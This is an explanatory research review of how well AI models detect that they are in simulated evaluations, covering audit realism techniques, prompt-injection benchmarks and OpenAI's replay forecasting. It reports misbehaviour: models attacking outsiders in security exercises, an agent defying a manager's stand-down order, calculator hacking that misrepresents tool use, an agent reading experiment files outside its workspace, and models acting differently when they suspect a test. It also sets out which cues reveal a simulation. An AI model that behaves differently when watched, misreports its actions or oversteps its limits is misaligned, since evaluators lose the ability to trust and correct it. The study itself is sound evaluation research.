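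The main experiment ran four chains of two rounds each at every turn, on 149 scenarios. The target model judged the results against 40 real transcripts, half from chats and half from Claude Code sessions. The researchers also tested DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding harness (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini). DISH intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model, so the auditor can still supply the user's messages and the tool results. The DISH experiment used 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each.

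| Target and judge | Critique refinement, 149 general scenarios | DISH, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | not in this experiment | 1% → 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Critique refinement helped with all four models, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the simulated run more than 90% of the time. The gains from DISH are less certain, and only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Gemini's gain disappeared when the researchers removed the harness's own instructions and reminders from the transcripts. This genuine harness text had made the run look more real, but the conversation itself was no more convincing than before. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with critique refinement produced the highest win rate for every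 model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

Copies of the target model shape the audit and then judge it, so the method might only be fitting that model's quirks. To check this, Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's coding audits and Opus 4.8 judge GPT-5.5's. The absolute figures changed, but both techniques still improved on ordinary Petri.

Extra rounds of criticism helped more than extra drafts. With Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrefined drafts barely changed it. The researchers think criticism helps more because each critique identifies a specific flaw that the auditor can remove, whereas a new draft may well repeat it. If that is right, an evaluator doesn't need to anticipate every inconsistency, because a copy of the target can point out many of them before the target sees them.

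### Realism at the expense of the test

The critics often made an audit more believable by suggesting changes that weakened it as a test. Judge models also scored how faithfully each audit carried out its scenario. For audits of GPT-5.5, this score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, with smaller drops for the other three models. The researchers then took the ten scenarios with the largest drops and replaced each copy of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8, one at a time. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques had considered the scenario's purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

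The gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at scenarios where the audit had stayed close to its purpose, so drift from that purpose doesn't explain them. But the audits still became longer and more gradual, with less pressure on the target and requests that were less openly harmful.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified figures, and it alerted outsiders even though a manager had ordered it to stand down. In the refined version, no one gave that order and emissions were within the limits, so GPT-5.5 used the authorised channel and left the decision to management. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and in the ordinary audit it refused a blunt request for drugs nine times. In the refined audit, its instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and it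 returned a ranked list of sellers before correcting itself a turn later.

Across all scenarios, judges scored the Claude models' conduct as more concerning under refinement and GPT-5.5's as less concerning. The target also faced a different request under refinement, which might have changed its conduct even if its suspicions had not changed. The scores therefore don't establish that the Claude models behaved worse because they no longer suspected a test.

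### The same task, real and simulated

A fairer test of the simulator uses the same task in the simulated and real sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original session. Neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These were everyday research tasks, so alarming scenarios can't explain the low win rates.

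In the earlier comparison by Souly and colleagues, most models did worse than chance on everyday work, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. (An accuracy reliably below 50% would mean that a model noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.)

The newer results suggest that stronger models can detect flaws that weaker ones miss. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each ordinary simulation with all 50 real sessions, the win rate was 46.9% for Haiku 4.5, 31.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 21.8% for Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for Opus 4.8. Each model was both target and judge, so the difference could come from how it behaved during the run. But in a small check on one scenario, Kissane and colleagues found that the win rate changed a lot with the judge and little with the target.

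A simulator that fools one generation of models may therefore not fool the next. The techniques can partly offset this. On the same comparison with all 50 sessions, critique refinement raised Opus 4.8's figure to 27.1% and DISH raised it to 29.0%, both still below Haiku 4.5's figure for the unimproved simulator.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The win rates changed depending on whether a transcript's instructions came before or after the conversation, especially for Opus 4.7. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found intransitive judgments, where a judge's preferences among transcripts did not form a consistent ranking.

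### Longer audits and the problem of isolating length

If contradictions pile up, long simulations should be easier to detect than short ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked whether critique refinement was the best use of compute. As an alternative, they gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, let it roll the conversation back, and didn't let it finish early. This used between 59% and 81% as much compute as critique refinement, depending on the target.

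The extra turns typically produced eight branches per audit for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. The researchers picked the most realistic branch using half of the real transcripts, then scored it against the other half. Scoring it against the same transcripts used to pick it would have inflated the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 26%.

Even the most realistic branches did worse than critique refinement. Their win rate was 18% compared with 28% for refinement on Sonnet 4.6, 1.6% compared with 5.9% on Opus 4.8, and 1.2% compared with 5.5% on GPT-5.5. The branches with the most concerning behaviour brought out more misbehaviour than the refined audits but were on average far less realistic. The selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which the researchers suggest could explain their low scores.

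That explanation is possible, but the experiment can't establish it. The 235 turns were spread over several branches, so there may have been no target with a continuous history that long. The auditor's fidelity to the scenario also fell, from between 0.85 and 0.88 on the first branch to around 0.5 from the fourth onwards, partly because later branches were incomplete and partly because the auditor began to improvise once it had finished the original test.

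Some other results count against a simple effect of length. The first branch of the long Sonnet 4.6 audits was typically 3.5 times as long as an ordinary audit, yet it won 13.7% of its comparisons, while the ordinary audit won 8.9%. Critique refinement made audits both longer and more realistic. The share that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. The refined audits were also better written, so they don't show that length is harmless, but any harm from the added length didn't outweigh the improvements.

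Judges may also pick out a simulated run by its length rather than by finding a contradiction in it. When Kissane and colleagues hid one audit among many real chats, the judge sometimes mentioned that the audit was much longer than the rest. Lim and Neo controlled for this by cutting their continuations and the real sessions to the same number of turns, and the win rates remained close, at 44% and 45%. But their auditor had at most three exchanges with the target, after a genuine history. The judge's verdict also depended mainly on which session the auditor had started from, which explained 92% of the variation in the continuations' win rates.

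To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would need to use one simulator and one set of tasks, stop both simulated and real runs after, say, 20, 100 and 500 steps, and compare them at each point. If the win rate kept falling as runs got longer, that would be good evidence that flaws accumulate.

### Agents that browse the web

Browser agents face a different test, indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues examined 4,608 runs by six models on four published benchmarks of such attacks. When asked what a run was for, the models identified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. Models also mentioned testing without being asked on three of the four benchmarks.

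The "more than half" figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for real browsing, because Sonnet 4.5 often mistakes real sessions for tests. The researchers' experiment on behaviour is more informative. Adding an explicit sign that the run was a test reduced the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark, DoomArena. An equally long addition that didn't mention testing had no such effect. So a model that recognises the benchmark may resist attacks there that would succeed in real use.

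Li and colleagues then built WARP, a program that generates more realistic attack tasks inside a synthetic browser environment. Attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time on its 50 tasks, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on the WASP benchmark. Rewriting the tasks for realism also made models less likely to recognise them as tests. But WARP's attacks also adapt and are meant to be more challenging. An explicit evaluation cue had a measured effect of 10.9 points, so awareness of being tested probably explains only a modest part of the gap of more than 50 points.

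### Reading a run and acting in one

A judge that compares finished transcripts of a simulated run and a real one has advantages over the agent in the simulated run. The judge is told that one of the transcripts is a test, and it can check late steps against early ones. If the simulator contradicts itself at step 180, the judge can reinterpret the earlier steps, but the agent has already taken 179 actions without that information. The agent is also working on a task and may never consider whether its environment is real.

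Whether an agent concludes that it is in a simulation also depends on its prior odds. Sonnet 4.6 picked out the refined audits in 74% of pairs. If it could label single runs just as accurately, it would be about 2.8 times as likely to label a run "simulated" when it was simulated as when it was real. This assumption is generous, because the model would have no real transcript for comparison. An agent that starts with odds of 10:1 in favour of reality, as in the example of 1,000 tests and 10,000 real uses, would still have odds of about 3.5:1 in favour of reality after that label. At GPT-5.5's 94%, the same calculation gives odds of about 1.6:1 that the run is simulated. A detectable flaw may therefore lead one model but not another to conclude that it is in a simulation.

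The agent has one advantage over the judge, because it can investigate. The electricity supplier's agent could reopen the customer's account, request a file it has no right to read, or compare a bill with the change log. The judge can use only the checks that the agent happened to make. If the simulator failed to keep the wrong flat number in the account and the agent never reopened it, the transcript would not show the mistake. The win rate is therefore not a strict upper bound on what an agent could discover by deliberately testing its surroundings.

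Pairwise judging is also a poor way to study very long runs, since the judge must read two transcripts at once. When Ahlqvist and colleagues chose their 20 Claude Code sessions for the win rate, they left out any longer than 70,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) so that the rest would fit in the weakest judge's context. In the comparison of matching tasks, they cut each transcript before the user's second message, which removes the later exchanges in which the electricity customer would reply about the wrong address.

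Researchers can read a model's reasoning during a run to see whether it asks, unprompted, if the run is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in simulated security exercises, most of the models they tested considered in a majority of runs whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They counted these separately from the runs in which a model worked on the assumption that the services were simulated, because a model can raise the possibility and then carry on as if the service were real.

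A lack of voiced suspicion is harder to interpret. In an experiment with 11 rounds of critique per turn, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.19 to under 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when it acted as a judge, it recognised the simulated run in 89% of pairs. The refined audits may have removed the flaws that the acting model noticed and left others that only a deliberate search would find. Or the model may have noticed something and not mentioned it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require changing the evidence during a run and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

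## What gives a simulation away during a long task

Agents often comment on their surroundings while they work, so the people who built a simulation can read what made an agent suspicious and check whether the agent was right. The largest set of such comments comes from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which another language model wrote every tool result.

### The institute's 100 simulated exercises

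*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested whether models would attack outsiders during a simulated security exercise, and most of them sometimes did. The model under test had to find a secret string on a particular machine. Its instructions listed the networks it was allowed to touch, but it also seemed to have internet access that nobody had mentioned. An automated pipeline wrote 100 such scenarios after the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer. No commands really ran, and the auditor, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, made up their output in the institute's own version of Petri.

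Each of these scenarios opened with a compaction summary of earlier failures. One summary describes 19 hours and 21 minutes of work, about 20 failed approaches and about 310,000 web requests, none of which took place. It also records that a service on the target machine restarts every night at about 02:14, and gives the exact second for two consecutive nights. The agent can compare these many details with later results. If it waits for the next restart, the auditor has to remember when it is due.

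Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through the scenarios, with a limit of 200 auditor turns per run. They report that in runs that used the whole budget, the target's median number of turns ranged from 146 for GPT-6 Astra to 196 for Mythos 5. They did not compact the history during these runs, so an agent could compare each new result with everything it had seen since the start. In that respect, the test was harder on the simulator than many real tasks of the same length would be.

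### Repairing the simulation while it runs

After GPT-6 Astra noticed flaws in early versions of the evaluation, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor simple tools for things it kept getting wrong, such as hashes, which a small program always computes correctly. They also told the auditor to watch for signs that the target had noticed an inaccuracy, and to rewrite the tool result without that inaccuracy. They gave the auditor more turns than usual so that it could go back, and warned it about mistakes it had made before.

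An agent might check the same unchanged file twice and get two different hashes. If it remarks on the mismatch, the auditor can roll back to just before the second check and supply the first hash again. Vojta objected to rollback because a contradiction with a much earlier event would force the evaluator to undo a lot of work.

When two simulated results contradict each other, the number of turns lost depends on which one was wrong. If it was the latest, the auditor only has to rewrite that result, even if it contradicts a much older fact. An early result is harder to fix if no later result can match it. If the auditor invents a file's hash at turn 10 and the agent opens the file at turn 110, the auditor has no practical way to write contents that fit the hash. It would have to go back to turn 10 and lose a hundred turns. The hash tool prevents this only if the auditor has already decided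 what is in the file.

Rollback also can't repair a mistake that the agent notices but never mentions. Even when Astra did mention mistakes, the researchers' automated tools sometimes missed its remarks about the simulation in full transcripts, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The researchers began to assess each message and block of reasoning separately.

### How often models called the results fabricated

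Even with these repairs, Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The share was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other six models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1).

The 89% counts every run with at least one confident statement, so it does not mean that Astra had a settled belief in nearly every run. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. It also often reasoned that it should treat the effects of its actions as real, whatever it suspected.

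The rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra fits the idea that stronger models notice more flaws. But even Anthropic's newer models rarely called their tool results fabricated. This may be because Opus 5 wrote those results and its output looks natural to other models from the same company. GPT-5.5 also stayed below 10%, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues used no other auditor, so their experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

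Models can also doubt that a service, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, is real without doubting their tools. They commonly described services both as simulated and as real, often within one run. Every model except Astra described them as real more often than as simulated.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's more recent models raised it much more often, but they still rarely called their tool results fabricated, so the scenario itself probably made them suspicious.

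Astra's result was very different in another simulator. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, the agents ran a lunar habitat for up to 24 four-hour shifts. A search of their reasoning during the first six shifts found "simulation" or a related word in only 1 of Astra's 33 episodes, compared with 54 of Grok 4.7's 72. A program based on NASA research computed the habitat's readings, so oxygen and carbon dioxide levels followed from the agent's commands, and no language model had to keep track of them.

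This may explain why Astra was so much less suspicious there, but the difference may also have other causes. A word search is a cruder measure than the institute's classifier, some of the recorded reasoning may be only a summary, and an agent has less reason to expect fakes when operating a habitat than in a security exercise. The comparison does show that the 89% figure applies to Astra in one kind of simulation, not to simulations in general.

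The habitat study also shows how easily an evaluator can conclude that a simulation has become convincing. After the researcher fixed the flaws agents had complained about, the words appeared in only three of the reports agents wrote in 672 episodes, and the agents didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. But Grok 4.7 still used the words in its private reasoning in three-quarters of its episodes.

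### Wrong values and broken software

Language models find it hard to invent values that a program would normally calculate, most obviously hashes. Running real code removes many of these errors, but the code can have faults too. In early versions of the habitat, crew members briefly vanished from their compartments, some flow rates had the wrong scale, and the displayed units sometimes didn't match the controls. A programmer can fix such a fault once for all later runs, but a language model's contradictions may change from one run to the next.

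Astra found a fault of this kind in the institute's evaluation. The auditor had written the code for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Astra read the code and saw that it compared text with a true-or-false value, so the condition could never be true. Souly and colleagues confirmed the bug. Human programmers make this mistake too, so on its own the bug is weak evidence of a simulation. It would be stronger evidence if it kept people from passing the puzzle on a site with millions of visitors, because somebody would already have reported it.

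An agent can also recognise a simulation that contains no mistakes. One agent in the habitat study identified the underlying program, BioSim, from its sensor names and the way it reported readings. Others took the crew's placeholder names as a sign of a test. The researcher renamed the sensors, hid the reporting conventions and gave the crew the names of living astronauts. In one early episode, an agent went outside its workspace, read the files that ran the experiment, and found the attack labelled as test material. These cues have little to do with the simulated world's consistency. An evaluator can remove them easily, but only after learning that they exist.

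### Clocks

A real clock keeps running while an agent thinks, but a simulated clock moves only when a rule advances it. Under the habitat's first rules, timestamps counted up from zero, and two readings in the same shift could show the same time. On the first shift, the equipment read zero because nothing had run yet, and an agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". The researcher switched to calendar dates, ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrived, and made every tool call move the clock forward a little.

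That last repair resembles the feature that gave *Trilemma* away as a simulation. *Trilemma* has five agents divide up work in a simulated company's messaging system before a deadline half an hour after the task board opens. Of the 350 agents in 70 runs with seven open-weight models, 38 (11%) noticed that the environment was simulated but treated nothing else as constructed. About 85% of their remarks concerned the clock. One agent worked out that each check for new messages took about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. In a real office, the deadline would have arrived even if the agent had done nothing.

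An evaluator could let the clock follow real time, but then a habitat test that covers 120 hours would take that long to run. Moving the clock forward in irregular steps would be harder to spot, though an agent might still notice that time passes only when it acts.

Noticing the clock rarely led to wider doubts. Of the 38 agents that noticed it, 30 ran on GLM models, which seldom went on to question the people or the purpose of the task. Another 90 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed, and 71 of those ran on two DeepSeek models. Every model faced the same clock, so the difference lies in how each one interpreted it.

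*Trilemma* also shows how easy it is to overcount. A judge model first listed 3,768 sentences that seemed to step outside the story. A second check kept only 1,417, because most of the rejected sentences described the agents' situation correctly. For instance, an agent that calls itself "event-driven" is describing how a real office assistant would also work. The habitat study's word search had no such check, so some of Grok's mentions may refer to the plant as a modelled system.

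### Automated replies

Whenever an agent in the institute's evaluation asked its user a question, it got the same answer: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs of the ten scenarios where it had most often gone out of bounds in early testing. In its reasoning, Astra sometimes correctly described the reply as scripted.

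But a scripted reply is weak evidence that the world is simulated. The message is the default in a standard evaluation harness, which can run on real systems as easily as on simulated ones, and a company that leaves an agent to work overnight might use something similar. The reply shows only that nobody is reading the agent's questions. The electricity supplier's agent would have better grounds for suspicion if its customer gave the same answer to questions about her address, her bill and her moving date, because a real customer who wanted something would answer each one differently.

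Prepared messages can also make an agent doubt that its environment is real. One agent in *Trilemma* wondered whether the environment had "pre-seeded" a reply from the manager. Others attributed an odd timestamp or sender to the scenario's writer, though real messaging systems produce such oddities too.

### False alarms

Astra also reported flaws that were not there. It counted 63 characters in a SHA-256 hash, which has 64 in its usual written form, and suspected that the hash was synthetic. Souly and colleagues checked the hash and counted all 64.

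The environment was simulated, so Astra reached a correct conclusion from a false observation. On a real server, the same miscount would have made a genuine file look fake. This is a problem for the claim that evidence of reality builds up over a long task, because an agent can mistake its own errors for contradictions in the world. If an agent misreads something like this once every 500 steps on average, it has a 33% chance of finding at least one false contradiction in a real task of 200 steps, and a 98% chance in one of 2,000. It can protect itself by repeating the check, preferably with a program that counts characters, but only if it suspects that it misread.

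Some false alarms come from faulty reasoning about facts that the model has read correctly. In a simulated replication of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of responses, the model cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment. Mythos 5 did so even though Anthropic had released it in June 2026. In about 1% of responses, the model took the agreement between GitHub and other sources on the date as a sign of a very good simulation. The researchers point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against simulation. Consistent feedback can't persuade a model that its surroundings are real if it treats both agreement and contradiction as signs of a fake.

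During ordinary work, AI agents seem to rarely say, wrongly, that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its agents. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 89% for Astra, because the tasks were different and a security exercise is more likely to make a model wonder whether it is in a simulation. But it does mean that models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation and say so, even when nobody has built a scenario to provoke it.

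### A certificate check that never ran

Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, taking a simulation to be real. When a program connects securely to a website, the site presents a certificate, digitally signed by a trusted company, stating that a certain public key belongs to that site. The site must also prove that it holds the matching private key. In one of the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 saw output showing a certificate for GitHub with a valid signature from DigiCert, one of these trusted companies. It reasoned that either it had reached GitHub or the simulation held GitHub's private key. It ruled out the second and concluded, "IT *IS* REAL GITHUB".

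The reasoning would have been good if the check had happened. But no program had contacted a website or verified a signature. The auditor had written what a successful check would print.

This seriously weakens the argument from unforgeable evidence, at least for simulated tools. Cryptographic proof was among the easiest things for the simulator to supply here, though it was supposed to be the hardest, and Mythos 5, a capable model, treated a successful check as decisive. An environment that only writes out the result of a check can always report success, so how much a successful check should count depends on how many simulated environments work that way.

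The argument is stronger against a sandbox, where the certificate check really runs and a fake GitHub would fail it. The evaluator controls the machine and could make the fake pass by adding their own signing authority to the trusted list, but an agent that looked up who had signed the certificate would see an unfamiliar name. Invented results can pass any check the agent runs through its tools, but they lead to errors elsewhere, as with the CAPTCHA. Real execution avoids many of those errors but exposes fake services to genuine checks. An evaluator can avoid that exposure by leaving the internet out of the exercise, but not if the purpose is to see what an agent does with internet access.

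Opus 5 considered whether the tool's "ok" was "itself synthesized", a possibility Mythos 5 had left out. In another excerpt, however, Mythos 5 concluded that the contents of the GitHub it was using were being generated as it accessed them, and it dismissed the certificate as part of the fake. Järviniemi and colleagues picked these excerpts for clarity, so the excerpts don't indicate how often each line of reasoning occurs, but they do show that one model can interpret the same kind of evidence in opposite ways.

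### Does detection rise with the length of the run?

A longer run gives a model more chances to say that its surroundings are fake, even if the evidence never builds up. If Astra had the same chance of saying so at every turn, 89% over 146 turns would mean about 1.5% per turn, and about 26% of 20-turn runs would include such a statement. If Vojta's argument is right, the chance per turn rises as the run goes on. A single figure for whole runs can't distinguish a constant chance from a rising one.

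However, the habitat study has some evidence on timing, which suggests that suspicion can arise early. In 52 of the 54 episodes where Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation before the attack, it first did so in the first shift, while it was looking over the plant. The share of its episodes with such a mention fell to 17% once the attack messages began in the seventh shift. Grok may not have changed its mind, since the messages gave it something else to think about. But it evidently did not need a long series of contradictions to consider that it might be in a simulation. The lower rate of suspicion in the closed-loop episodes of *SayDo* also suggests that suspicion need not build up over a longer task, although those episodes differ from the single-answer ones in more than length.

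There is also some evidence that models question their tool results more often in longer runs. Järviniemi and colleagues allowed 50 turns in their replication of the July incident and 200 in the 100 scenarios, and models generally questioned their tool results less often in the replication. Mythos 5 did so in 9% of the replication runs. But length may not explain the difference, because the replication also used a different scenario, and its simulator had better material in the transcripts of the real incident.

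In the same replication, the researchers interrupted 25 runs after every turn to ask Mythos 5 about the maintainer. As its attack went on, it said more and more often that he was simulated. To check whether evidence explained this, the researchers had Opus 5 judge the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 found that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, counted neither way in six, and supported a link in only one. Mythos 5 also gave more clearly invalid justifications as the number of turns increased.

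No published study appears to have varied only the length of a run. Such a study would need real runs as a control. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether a model had talked itself into believing its surroundings were fake or had found more and more flaws in the simulation.

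## Replaying records of real use

An evaluator with records of real use can start a test from them instead of inventing a whole world. Suppose the electricity supplier has kept a complete record of its old agent's dealings with the customer who moved. The supplier can show a new agent everything up to her latest email and let it take over from there. The account entries, the bill and the complaint all come from real events, so the evaluator doesn't have to make them consistent.

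Replay is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no simulated test can match real feedback over a long task. A model that takes over after 200 recorded steps has 200 steps of real feedback. This feedback is good evidence that the history happened, but not that the model's next action will have any effect. A live run and a replay can contain the same history, so an agent that knows about replay can't tell from the history which one it is in.

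The evaluator then has to simulate only what comes after the recorded history. If a simulator has a 0.5% chance of making a noticeable error at each step, it has about a 90% chance of completing 20 steps without one, compared with about 37% for 200 steps.

### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a replay method called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

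1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is their forecast.
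5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The last step makes the method unusual. A Petri audit of an invented scenario has no real counterpart, so nobody can check later whether the target would have acted the same way in real use. OpenAI also uses replay in its published safety reports. For example, the *GPT-5.5* system card estimates rates of disallowed content from a production-like sample of user traffic.

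The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool results. It left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so its results are mainly about chat. A separate experiment covered agents.

### Whether models recognise a replay

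Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations and compared the results with real traffic and with six groups of traditional tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics exam. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the finished transcripts and classified each as real use or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation and for metagaming. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

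| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three replay rates are lower than the rates for real traffic, by a factor of at most 2.6. The largest gap is based on few cases, roughly 50 real conversations and 20 replayed ones out of about 300,000 of each.

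In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggests that replay without simulated tools produces less suspicion than real use because models tend to mention evaluations when a tool throws an error or a file has changed since they last read it. If so, small surprises like these in real feedback sometimes make a model more suspicious.

The contrast with traditional tests is less informative about simulators than it looks. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it recognized those tests mostly by obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Those signs come from the task, so a more consistent environment would not remove them. The replayed transcripts were also real up to the last response. The close match shows that regenerating one response doesn't make a real conversation look like a test, but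 inventing a convincing conversation is much harder.

### A forecast that missed by a factor of 21

The forecasts are a separate check, because a replay could look real to the model and still bring out different behaviour. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. At that error, the forecast for an actual rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7.

Replay was also good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues compared this with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 7.

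The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Replay did better than that assumption on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The researchers revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the data they used to check them.

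The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2, which was 11.0, would have been off by a factor of only about three.

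The errors could have come from changes in what users asked for or from differences between the replay environment and the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. These requests came from the right period and the right model's users, so any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's real behaviour pointed to the environment. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect environment. They suspect that the main problem was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

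GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have found the replay suspicious. The forecast for how often it would say in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation was 2.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 2.2. The replay gave a close estimate of this rate but understated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. An environment can therefore change what a model does without giving it any reason to doubt that the environment is real. Similarly, plans that worked in the imitation of ALFWorld in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* usually failed in the original program.

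This partly supports and partly weakens the claim about feedback. It counts against the idea that a model will notice when its environment is wrong, but it also means a test can mislead evaluators even if the model notices nothing.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their automated audit on a replay of that release, the audit found it. They call this evidence limited because it involves only one, fairly common behaviour.

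### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents are harder to replay because their next response may depend on commands they haven't run yet. Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI staff, all from sessions for which the company had a full record of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn. A turn can include many tool calls, because the agent keeps working until it is ready to answer the user.

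GPT-5.4 played the tools, with four aids:

- The original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result, and for a similar call it could adapt the recorded one. It could also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files that the staff member had not yet added to version control. The simulator could run commands on this copy and return the real output.
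- A database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which showed what the output of a particular tool normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then read the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when it used all four. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains added up.

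This is far better than the results for invented environments. In the main experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, an auditor invented the whole scenario, and neither critique refinement nor DISH alone raised any model's win rate above 26%. The results aren't directly comparable because the judges and tasks differed. OpenAI's simulator also had much less to invent and much better material to work from.

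There are some reasons to be cautious about the 49.5%. The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might find flaws that this one missed. The agent was also GPT-5.4 in the real version but GPT-5.5 in the simulated one. If the judge found GPT-5.5's way of working more natural, this could have hidden flaws in the tool results. A single average also can't show whether the simulator did worse on longer turns, which the argument about accumulating evidence implies it would.

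When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI. This is the easiest case to simulate, because a model redoing its own work is likely to repeat many of the same tool calls. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but only GPT-5.4's results were compared with real data.

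### When the new agent does something else

The original trajectory is most useful while the new agent does roughly what the old one did. Suppose the electricity supplier replays the address change from the beginning with a more careful agent. The old agent entered the wrong flat number, and the customer complained. The new one asks her to confirm the number first. The record contains no answer to that question, and the recorded complaint no longer makes sense because the new agent avoided the mistake.

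If a new agent has a 95% chance of making the same choice as the old one at each step, it has a 36% chance of matching the record for 20 steps and about a 1 in 28,000 chance of matching it for 200. These figures exaggerate the problem, because many differences are harmless. An agent that reads two files in the opposite order will soon match the record again, though one that deletes a file the old agent kept may never do so.

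*AgentOrch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out procedures through connected services, took tool calls recorded on real services and replayed them one at a time in a simulated version. The side effects matched 99.32% of the time. However, no model planned anything in this check, so it doesn't show how the simulated services would respond to actions outside the recordings.

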